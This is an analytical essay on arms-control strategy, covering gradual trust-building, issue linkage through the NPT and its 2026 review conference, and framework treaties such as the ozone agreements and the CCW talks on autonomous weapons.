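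It is harder to show that Osgood's method caused these results. According to an article from the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, but Bidgood's archival evidence shows only that Kennedy's White House files list it, in one case as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also just been through the Cuban missile crisis, which gave both of them a strong reason to reach an agreement. By 1991 the Cold War was over, and the two presidents were giving up weapons they no longer much wanted. Concessions sometimes bring concessions in return, but in these examples both leaders already wanted to ease tension.

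### How large the first step should be

Bidgood notes Nicholas Wheeler's objection to GRIT. Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, points out that a state that behaves well over small matters may still cheat over large ones, where it has more to gain. Some arithmetic shows when this objection defeats the case for GRIT.

Suppose a government thinks its partner is trustworthy with probability 0.6. For each unit at stake, the government gains 1 if the partner honours the deal and loses 2 if the partner betrays it. A deal with 10 units at stake then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the government should refuse.

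Now suppose it begins with a trial of size 1 and goes on to the full deal only if the partner honours the trial. If every cheat betrays at once, a trustworthy partner brings both gains and a cheat does only 2 units of damage, so the plan is worth 0.6 × (1 + 10) − 0.4 × 2 = 5.8. But if every cheat honours the trial and then betrays the full deal, the plan is worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × (1 − 20) = −1, which is slightly better than making the full deal immediately but worse than making no deal.

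The trial is worth having mainly for what the government learns, and it learns nothing from a successful trial if every cheat would cooperate in it too. With these payoffs, no single deal of any size is worth making unless the partner is trustworthy with a probability above two-thirds. Imagine 100 possible partners, 60 of them trustworthy and 40 not. If 10 of the cheats betray the trial, 90 partners remain, and 60 of those are trustworthy, which is exactly two-thirds. So the government should go on to the full deal after a successful trial only if more than a quarter of cheats would have betrayed it in the trial.

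The size of each step affects whether cheats reveal themselves. Suppose a cheat earns 2 per unit by betraying and 1 per unit by behaving well. Betraying a trial of size 1 earns it 2. Waiting earns it 1 now and 20 later if the full deal goes ahead, so it will wait if it thinks the chance of that deal is above 5 percent. Betraying a trial of size 5 earns it 10, so it will wait only if it thinks the chance is above 25 percent. More cheats will therefore betray the larger trial, but each betrayal will do more damage.

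| Plan | If all cheats betray the trial | If all cheats wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full deal of 10 at once | −2 (no trial) | −2 (no trial) |
| Trial of 1, then 10 | 5.8 | −1 |
| Trial of 5, then 10 | 5 | 3 |

The 3 in the last row is a little misleading because it combines the government's gain of 5 from the trial, which everyone honours, with its average loss of 2 in the full deal. The government would do better to stop after the trial, but it doesn't know that the cheats are waiting for the full deal.

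*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models two partners who are each unsure of the other. They choose the stakes of their relationship together, but decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. In one equilibrium they start small, and this is the only equilibrium that survives a strong condition on renegotiation, meaning roughly that the partners can revise their plan as they go. In Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the stakes also generally grow over time, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first, but trustworthy and untrustworthy types separate quickly, unlike in the 1999 result. Governments can rarely bind themselves to a schedule of future treaties, so the model with renegotiation is probably closer to arms control, which suggests that governments would learn about each other slowly.

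In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) ran an experiment on a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Subjects played it twice and sometimes chose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. The theory behind the experiment assumes that some people cooperate if they think their opponent is likely enough to do the same. *Starting Small* explains that, under this assumption, cooperation benefits when the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger".

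For arms control, this means that a first agreement should involve some temptation to cheat. Two governments learn little about each other's honesty over missiles from an agreement that neither could gain by breaking. They also need to be able to tell whether the other side complied, or the trial cannot separate honest partners from cheats. In the arithmetic, a partner's character is fixed, but a new government may not honour an agreement that the last one kept.

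### What became of the Stage I measures

Supporters of comprehensive negotiation reply that the subjects of the narrow treaties of the following decades came from the comprehensive talks, so the two approaches were never really rivals. The table lists eight measures from Stage I of the Outline that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published in 1962, and what followed each.

| Stage I measure | What followed | How it compares with the Outline |
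|---|---|---|
| Direct communication between leaders | US–Soviet hotline agreement, June 1963 | Two capitals only, with no link to the UN Secretary-General |
| Halt to nuclear tests | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963; Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, September 1996 | The 1963 treaty allows underground tests; the 1996 treaty is not in force |
| No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | Same ban, but no inspection before launch |
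| No transfer of nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Very close, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
| Notice of manoeuvres | Helsinki Final Act, August 1975 | A political commitment, mainly for large exercises in Europe |
| 30 percent cut in delivery vehicles | SALT I, May 1972 (a freeze); INF Treaty, December 1987; START I, July 1991 | Cuts by two countries only, and decades later |
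| Ceilings on armed forces | No treaty; political limits on troops in Europe, July 1992 | No worldwide ceilings |
| Halt to fissile production for weapons | No treaty | Four nuclear powers announced halts of their own in the 1990s |

The hotline was the quickest of these and perhaps the clearest case of a measure worth having on its own. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, which began working at the end of August. It was a teleprinter line that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

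Schelling suggested in 1960 that the American and Soviet governments settle in advance who would contact whom in a crisis. The hotline did this and required no inspectors, arms cuts or Senate vote. Neither side could gain much by breaking the agreement, so it was easy to reach but a poor test of whether either would honour a more demanding one.

The Outer Space Treaty took longer, although the main idea was already familiar. In a 1960 speech to the United Nations, President Eisenhower had proposed keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. In October 1963 the General Assembly welcomed American and Soviet statements that neither intended to put such weapons there. In 1967 the two countries and many others turned the pledge into a treaty that also banned placing these weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies.

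The negotiators left out much of what the Outline had attached to the same ban, including inspections of space vehicles and missiles before launch and limits on making and testing rocket boosters. The treaty also permits missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The Soviet Union soon tested a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the American government decided that these tests did not break the treaty. States could accept the ban more easily without inspection, and they also gave up less, since missiles on land and in submarines could already do most of what an orbiting bomb would do.

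Four of the eight measures led to an agreement within little more than six years of the Outline. These agreements required the two superpowers to give up relatively little. The test ban let them keep testing underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted other countries. Measures that would have taken weapons or soldiers away from the superpowers themselves took decades or never produced a treaty. This is roughly what we would expect if governments accept narrow measures on their merits, and it also supports the warning that a high success rate can come from choosing easy subjects.

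The dates give less support to the claim about the agenda, because the Outline mostly collected ideas that were already circulating before the talks on general and complete disarmament began. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*, the Soviet Union first proposed a separate test ban in 1955. In 1957 the American negotiator Harold Stassen gave Zorin a plan for a "partial agreement". Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* already contained a temporary halt to tests, an end to fissile production for weapons, and a promise by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. It also mentioned future American and Soviet forces of 2.1 million each, the same figure that appeared in the Outline five years later.

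Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, remarks that arms control "has never wanted for ideas and proposals, only for success and impact", and puts much of the blame on domestic opposition. The comprehensive talks probably helped more by providing a place to meet than by supplying ideas. The Eighteen-Nation Committee brought American and Soviet diplomats together regularly in Geneva, where they signed the hotline memorandum and later worked out much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

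The Outline covered almost every military activity of its day, so it would also match many later treaties by chance. Some narrow treaties had other origins. Twelve governments banned military activity in Antarctica in 1959, before either superpower had presented its draft, and the 1971 ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed had no counterpart in Stage I. The table can therefore show that governments were able to agree on some measures separately after failing to agree on them together, but not that the failed talks made the later treaties possible or that the treaties would have come sooner without them.

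Stassen called American acceptance of a test halt "inseparable" from Soviet acceptance of an end to fissile production. The two governments later dropped that condition, and the test ban went ahead without the production halt. Supporters of narrow agreements can argue that keeping the condition would have prevented the test ban too. Their opponents can argue that dropping it lost the United States its best chance of a production halt. The first argument is more likely to be right because the Soviet Union had shown little interest in a production halt in 1957, but nobody tried insisting on both.

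The successful treaties may also have been less narrow than they appear. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 belonged to a wider political settlement. The Soviet government feared a West German bomb, and the test ban made one much harder to develop. During the treaty talks, American and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to seek nuclear weapons if West Berlin were safe, and that West Berlin would be safer if West Germany did without them. The United States meanwhile promised to keep a large force in Germany. If Cameron is right, the governments that accepted a treaty limited to nuclear testing were also settling questions about Berlin, West German nuclear weapons and the American army's future in Europe.

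## The case for trading a few linked issues in one package

If the 1963 test ban rested partly on understandings about Berlin and German nuclear weapons, even a treaty with one main rule may need a supporting trade on other subjects. Some scholars of bargaining conclude that governments should bundle only a few issues, choosing those that let each side gain a lot where the other gives up little.

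The idea of linking issues comes from economics. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied the theory of exchange to diplomacy. They argued that two governments that value concessions differently can both gain by swapping them, as traders do with goods. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding or removing an issue can create a zone of agreement where there was none, but can also shrink or destroy an existing one.

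### A worked example

Suppose states X and Y are discussing three measures. Under measure A, Y opens its missile factories to inspectors. Under B, X withdraws its bombers from a base near Y's border. Under C, Y gives up a missile defence system. Each state compares a deal with no deal, which it values at zero.

| Measures in the deal | Value to X | Value to Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | Y refuses |
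| B | −2 | +4 | X refuses |
| C | +1 | −3 | Y refuses |
| A and B | +3 | +2 | Both accept |
| A and C | +6 | −5 | Y refuses |
| B and C | −1 | +1 | X refuses |
| A, B and C | +4 | −1 | Y refuses |

Only one of the seven possible deals works, and it combines two of the three measures. Negotiators would sign nothing if they took the measures one at a time or insisted on settling all three. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, a dispute over missile defence blocked far larger cuts in much the same way.

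X might try to keep C in the package by compensating Y. Y would need something worth more than 1 to accept, which would leave X with less than the 3 it gets by dropping C. If C were worth 6 to X instead of 1, the full package would give X 9 and Y −1. X could then give Y something worth 4, and both would do better than with A and B alone.

The arithmetic supports including any issue on which the winner gains more than the loser loses, as long as the winner can compensate the loser. This applies to packages of any size, so the case for keeping one small is practical. Sebenius warns of unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, and the amount of information negotiators need. The number of possible deals to compare rises from seven with three issues to 1,023 with ten.

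### Valuation, ratification and enforcement

The example assumes that everyone knows the numbers. In practice, only Y knows how much inspections would harm it, and it has a reason to exaggerate. The deal on A and B creates a total gain of 5. If X insists on at least 4 and Y on at least 3, they will fail to agree even though a good deal exists. Trading across issues makes bluffing easier, because outsiders cannot easily check how many inspections a bomber base is worth to a government.

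It also treats each state as a single person. The US Senate approves a treaty by a two-thirds vote, which means 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. Suppose 20 senators oppose measure A and a different 20 oppose measure B. Either measure alone would get 80 votes, but a package of both would get 60 and fail if senators vote against any package that contains something they oppose.

But linkage can also build domestic support by giving a stake in the deal to people who would otherwise stay out of the debate. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union and found that more linkage went with more liberalisation. Farmers usually lobby hard against foreign competition, but when a deal also covers other goods, exporters have a reason to lobby for it. Few industries stand to gain from a missile treaty,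 so arms negotiators probably have less of this support.

In theory, linking two agreements can lead a government to keep one it would otherwise break. Suppose a government would gain 2 by cheating on a missile treaty and lose 5 if the treaty collapsed, and would gain 4 by cheating on a test ban and lose 3 if the ban collapsed. If cheating ends only the agreement violated, the government will keep the missile treaty and break the test ban. If its partner threatens to end both agreements after any violation, the government would still gain 4 by cheating on the test ban but would lose 8. Cheating on both would gain it 6 and lose it 8, so it keeps both. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating "slack enforcement power" from one agreement to the other.

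Spagnolo adds that the effect reverses when the issues are complements, meaning roughly that each is worth more alongside the other. If a limit on missiles is worth little without a limit on bombers, losing one limit already destroys most of the value of both, so the threat to end the other adds little. Supporters of comprehensive agreements say that arms limits are complements because states substitute one weapon for another. If so, linked punishments may be weakest where these supporters most want a bundle.

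Linked punishments can also spread a failure. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* models cooperation at home and abroad as connected, so that a broken promise in one can end cooperation in the other. A government might also hesitate to carry out the threat, because doing so would end a treaty that still served its interests. Linking issues can also reduce the number of members. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that tying a second issue to a public good, such as a clean environment, may increase cooperation on the public good but reduce it on the other issue.

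Finally, the table applies only if both sides carry out their half of the trade. If Y opens its factories in the first year and X is due to withdraw its bombers in the tenth, X will by then have most of what it wanted. Only the withdrawal will remain, which is a loss of 2 for X, so X will have a strong incentive to delay.

### Trades and threats

A government can also use linkage to extract a concession without offering anything new. Tollison and Willett thought most of the well-known cases of their time were of this kind, with countries trying to use their strength or veto power on one issue to gain concessions on others.

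Suppose X and Y could agree on a hotline worth 1 to X and 3 to Y, but X refuses to sign unless Y also accepts measure A, the factory inspections. Y may give in, because it would still get 3 − 2 = 1 from the pair, which is better than nothing. But compared with signing the hotline agreement separately, Y has lost 2 and X has gained 5. A trade is mutual only if both sides do better than they would have by settling the issues separately, and Y's acceptance alone doesn't show that.

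Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, popularized this kind of pressure as "linkage." When Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet government wanted to begin talks on strategic arms. Nixon and Kissinger delayed, hoping that Moscow would first help with Vietnam and the Middle East. The talks opened that November without much Soviet help on either.

In May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow two weeks later and signed SALT I, apparently because they valued better relations with Washington more than a gesture of support for their ally. Kissinger's defenders can cite this episode, but the Soviet government's decision not to link the war to arms control does not show that American pressure changed its conduct. When Soviet-backed Cuban troops intervened in Angola in 1975, Kissinger protested but still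 went to Moscow in January 1976 to continue the arms talks.

The threat to withhold arms talks was weak because the United States also wanted limits on Soviet missiles, so withholding them hurt Washington too. Soviet leaders also could not offer peace in Vietnam in exchange, because they could not simply order North Vietnam to make peace.

Some links also make more sense to the parties than others. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) argued that governments redefine issues and the links between them as their knowledge and objectives change. He distinguished tactical links, which a government makes only for bargaining advantage, from substantive ones, which the parties accept because they understand the subjects to be connected. The link between missile limits and the war in Vietnam was tactical. Civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons are linked substantively because a plant that enriches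 uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade

The NPT builds on that connection. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear states' promise to negotiate on disarmament. Proposals to offer other countries AI chips in return for limits on their use follow a similar pattern.

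| Duty | Who mainly carries it | How exact | When due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear states | Complete ban | On joining |
| Not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone | Nuclear states | Complete ban | On joining |
| To accept IAEA inspection of civilian nuclear material | Non-nuclear states | Detailed agreement with the agency | Within 18 months of starting talks with it |
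| To share civilian nuclear technology | States that have it | "Fullest possible exchange" | No date |
| To negotiate on nuclear disarmament | All, but chiefly nuclear states | "In good faith" | No date for finishing |

This imbalance is partly due to the subject matter. An inspector can check whether a country without bombs is diverting uranium, and the rule is the same for everyone. A disarmament schedule would have reopened the disputes over balance and inspection that the United States and the Soviet Union had just failed to resolve in Geneva. The disarmament article also calls for negotiations on a separate treaty on general and complete disarmament, which postpones the problem again.

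Bargaining power explains the rest. The two superpowers wrote the main drafts, and neither would accept a timetable. Non-aligned countries on the Geneva committee wanted the treaty tied to specific steps such as a full test ban. They got the promise to negotiate, a conference every five years to review progress, and an initial term of 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period.

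The 1995 decision on how long to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the non-nuclear states their best leverage. A majority was enough to extend the treaty, and supporters of a permanent extension had one, but a contested vote would have left the losers resentful. So diplomats combined the permanent extension with a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996. The United States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted because Israel had stayed outside the treaty. The conference adopted all of this without a vote.

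The extension was complete the same day, but the test ban is still not in force. The Middle East zone does not exist, and a dispute about it broke up the 2015 review conference. Like Y when it opens its factories in the first year, the non-nuclear states had given up their leverage in exchange for promises that others would have to keep later. They might have done better with a series of shorter extensions, but each renewal would have put the treaty at risk, and most of them wanted it to survive.

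The NPT is doubtful proof that linkage works. A country such as Sweden or Egypt gains when its neighbours do not acquire nuclear weapons, whether or not the nuclear states give up their own. The five recognised nuclear states still have their weapons after more than half a century, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. If the other members had joined mainly for disarmament, more of them would probably have left. Alliance guarantees also mattered, as the understandings over West Germany suggest. The NPT may therefore be closer to a single-issue treaty with some additional concessions than its reputation implies. Those concessions probably still mattered to undecided governments, and diplomats used them in the 1995 package to avoid a split.

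### The review conference of 2026

The members met again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 but did not agree on a document. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that this was the third failure in a row and that Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to its war in Ukraine. The last success was in 2010, when the hall broke into applause, as Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

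The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the draft changed over four weeks, as the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions. The last version no longer included passages on the urgency of disarmament, no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and a halt to fissile material production. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the Arms Control Association says the five nuclear states "methodically forced the removal" of commitments to begin disarmament negotiations.

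Viet told the delegates, "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy." Negotiators often seek consensus among 191 parties this way, but it is the opposite of a trade, in which each side keeps the provisions it values most and tolerates the other's. Viet's drafts lost much of what the non-nuclear states wanted, so those states had less reason to give way on anything else.

One paragraph was still in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. It included a line that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American and Israeli forces had begun a war against Iran on 28 February, and Iran wanted the conference to discuss those attacks rather than its own record. Viet never put the document forward for adoption.

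On the final day, the United States tried to save part of the package by moving seven paragraphs on the review process into a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, Russia rejected it, and China objected to selecting "part of the package". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran among the opponents. Splitting the package might not have been enough. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025) reports that a preparatory meeting the year before nearly agreed on proposals for the review process alone, but also failed.

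Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, though they can't ignore them. The Iran paragraph was measure C in the example. But the Middle East resolution, also a regional issue, helped close the deal in 1995. Whether such an issue helps depends on who wants it and what they will concede in return. Chatham House also doubts that removing Iran from the text would have been enough, since another dispute might have caused the talks to fail.

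The review document was a new package that required consensus, and its failure left the original trade in place. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded governments that their obligations under the treaty remain.

### Evidence from alliance negotiations

Single cases like the NPT can't show how often linkage helps, because historians tend to remember the packages that succeeded. To include failures too, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined a database of European military alliances with failed alliance talks recorded in diplomatic histories. His data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

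He then looked for talks in which one side also offered something economic. These were rare, with 12 involving trade and 8 involving aid. Such offers did not always work. In 1877 the British government asked Austria-Hungary how much money it wanted for an alliance against Russia, but the two did not form one.

Poast focused on trade offers from 1860 onwards, when a treaty between Britain and France made freer trade an accepted part of European diplomacy. He matched each negotiation that included an offer with similar ones that did not, and compared how often they succeeded. An offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

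That figure may overstate the effect of linkage, because historians may have left out offers made in talks that failed. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data fell to 23 points, and the true effect could be smaller. The sample also includes at most a dozen trade offers, so changing the outcome of one would move their success rate by at least 8 points.

He later applied the same method to the years 1815 to 1859, matching talks on features such as the number of states, whether they shared borders and whether a crisis was under way. In this period, a trade offer appeared to reduce the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He warned against relying on so few cases, but the contrast fits the theory, since governments valued trade deals less before 1860. Alternatively, making an offer may have made a government look desperate.

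Skeptics such as Downs and colleagues would object that governments add issues mainly when they already expect to agree, so offers to link issues may reflect likely agreement more than they cause it. Matching removes this problem only if it accounts for everything that made agreement likely, and a diplomat's private sense that a deal was close is hard to record. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, provides some separate evidence that links also help agreements last. Among buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and make risky allies, those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations, and their allies broke the terms less often.

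Poast argues that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work in most other negotiations, but this is doubtful for arms limits. Allies want each other to be strong against a common opponent, whereas parties to an arms treaty are usually limiting their ability to fight each other. Allies also tend to find out in a war whether a promise was good, while a state can hide banned missiles for years. The study does support the narrower conclusion that an offer on an unrelated subject can bring reluctant governments to sign if they value the offer. But a government can cancel a trade concession in weeks, while its partner may need years to rebuild the weapons it scrapped, so the partner that disarms takes the larger risk.

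## The case for a framework treaty with protocols added later

Negotiators who trade issues in a package have to settle the terms before anyone signs. If they can't agree on terms, or don't yet know enough to set any, they can sign a framework treaty that sets out aims and provides for regular meetings, and leave the binding limits to later, optional protocols.

A government gives up little by joining a framework treaty, so even doubters may join early. Their officials then report data, attend meetings and hear the same experts as other members, and some may conclude that the problem is worse than they thought. Members can also write rules for one weapon or substance at a time, as the evidence comes in, without reopening what they already agreed.

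The design's weakness is that membership requires so little of governments. A government can point to its seat at the meetings when voters ask what it is doing about a problem, and the framework then replaces the rules it was supposed to produce. If members decide by consensus, a government that wants no rules also has a good reason to join, because only members can block them.

### The ozone agreements

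The best-known success of this design comes from environmental diplomacy. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. When governments began to negotiate, each side proposed a rule that its own industry could meet easily. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict spray cans, which several of them had already done at home, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity, which its factories were not fully using.

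They could not settle this dispute in time for the Vienna Convention of March 1985, so the convention set no limit on any gas. The parties promised to take "appropriate measures", share research and meet regularly. The same conference passed a resolution calling for talks to produce a CFC protocol by 1987 if possible.

Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Officials and experts compared policies at workshops in Italy and Virginia in 1986. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of five CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers.

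The Montreal Protocol had an unusually strong procedure for changing its limits. If members failed to reach consensus, they could tighten the limit on a gas already on the list by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limit then bound every member, including those that had voted against it, without further ratification. Adding a new gas required an amendment, which each country ratified separately. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

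Ozone protection was easier to negotiate than arms control for several reasons. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate and could check production figures. The largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. American officials estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the costs. Giving up CFCs also didn't weaken a country militarily, so governments had little reason to fear acting first.

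The Montreal Protocol was also a package. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave importers a reason to join, and it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join until after the richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change. The framework got governments negotiating, but some of the most important ones joined because of the trade restrictions and the fund.

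The Vienna Convention's own contribution is hard to judge. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the convention entered into force, so the convention's formal procedures cannot have produced it. The 1985 resolution probably mattered more, because it specified a kind of instrument and a date. The 1992 climate convention applied the same design to a harder problem, since nearly every industry burns fossil fuels. Its first protocol, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, set no emission limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

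### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main framework treaty in arms control is the CCW of 1980, which has 128 parties. It began with three protocols. The first bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, the second restricts mines and booby traps, and the third restricts incendiary weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can add others later. The United States joined in 1995 with the first two and accepted the incendiary weapons protocol only in 2009.

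The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows the design at its best. Armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, but none yet depended on them. The members banned the use and transfer of these weapons but still allowed lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs. In 2003 they added a fifth protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

None of these rules took away a weapon that a major army considered essential. The requirement for consensus, which has paralysed the Conference on Disarmament too, obstructed proposals that would have done so. Members can also use this requirement to block a review of existing rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that about 20 countries wanted to set aside time to discuss the incendiary weapons protocol, but that Russia and Cuba blocked this.

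Separate acceptance means that no state has to join a new protocol, but the protocol can still affect governments that stay out of it. It can embarrass them when they use the weapon, discourage their allies from hosting or buying it, and over time help create a customary rule that binds everyone. A state that wants to keep a weapon therefore has reason to stop others from banning it, even among themselves, and the consensus rule lets it block a protocol that would do so.

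### Leaving for the landmine and cluster munition treaties

In May 1996 CCW members tightened the mines protocol. They banned anti-personnel mines that standard detectors could not find and required many others to destroy or deactivate themselves, but still let armies use mines. That October the Canadian government invited countries that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. The negotiators could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

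Another group of states did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, in talks known as the Oslo Process. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, identify four ways these talks differed from the CCW: the participants committed to a goal before they began, gave themselves two years, allowed voting, and let civil society groups take part. They started in 2007 and signed a convention in December 2008.

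| Weapon | Rule inside the CCW | Rule in the separate treaty | Members of the separate treaty | Major military powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Allowed if detectable, with further limits on some types | Complete ban, including stocks | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions | None | Ban on nearly all types, including stocks | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |

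The Mine Ban Treaty has more members than the CCW, but none of the six powers in the table has joined it, although all six accept the CCW's weaker protocol on mines. Whether the stricter rule was worth losing these countries depends on who holds the weapons. Suppose the members of a strict treaty own 30 percent of the world's stock and destroy all of it. A weaker rule covering the owners of 90 percent would achieve the same reduction if it made them destroy a third of their weapons.

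Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, though some members might have scrapped old stocks anyway. Supporters of the separate treaties also expect them to influence countries that haven't joined. Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster munition ban has imposed "real reputational costs" on users. But they note that Russia and Ukraine have openly used these weapons, and in 2023 the United States began sending its own to Ukraine. Concern about reputation has not been enough to restrain states that are fighting a major war or supplying weapons for one.

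The cluster munition treaty also made it harder to adopt a weaker rule that would bind the big powers. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were prepared to accept a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them members of the stricter treaty, objected because they feared the protocol would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate. The CCW requires consensus, so their objection blocked the protocol, and the largest owners of these weapons have accepted no binding limit on them since.

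### The talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members decided in 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They set up a group of governmental experts, open to all members, which began work in 2017. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, most participants wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing such negotiations. The conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures and gave them ten days to meet in 2022.

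Some governments drafted rules without waiting for a stronger mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists a complete draft of a sixth protocol, submitted by fourteen delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria. Later that year the CCW's members gave the experts until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

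The experts adopted those elements by consensus in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. The agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons excludes systems whose operator decides the specific target and the time of attack. The experts also agreed that a responsible human command should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They wrote that responsibility for the weapon's use cannot pass to a machine.

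The experts reached consensus partly by leaving out the hardest rules. An earlier draft contained four paragraphs of prohibitions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed in its August working paper, ICRC (2026). The committee later pointed out that the experts had confirmed general principles of existing law without agreeing on specific bans. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

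### What governments wanted in November 2026

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution urging CCW members to start negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

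The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Governments had put forward very different plans for the experts' next mandate.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
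| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven states behind the fastest plan argued that negotiators could deal with the remaining disagreements while writing the protocol, without another round of discussion. According to Khaama Press, Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

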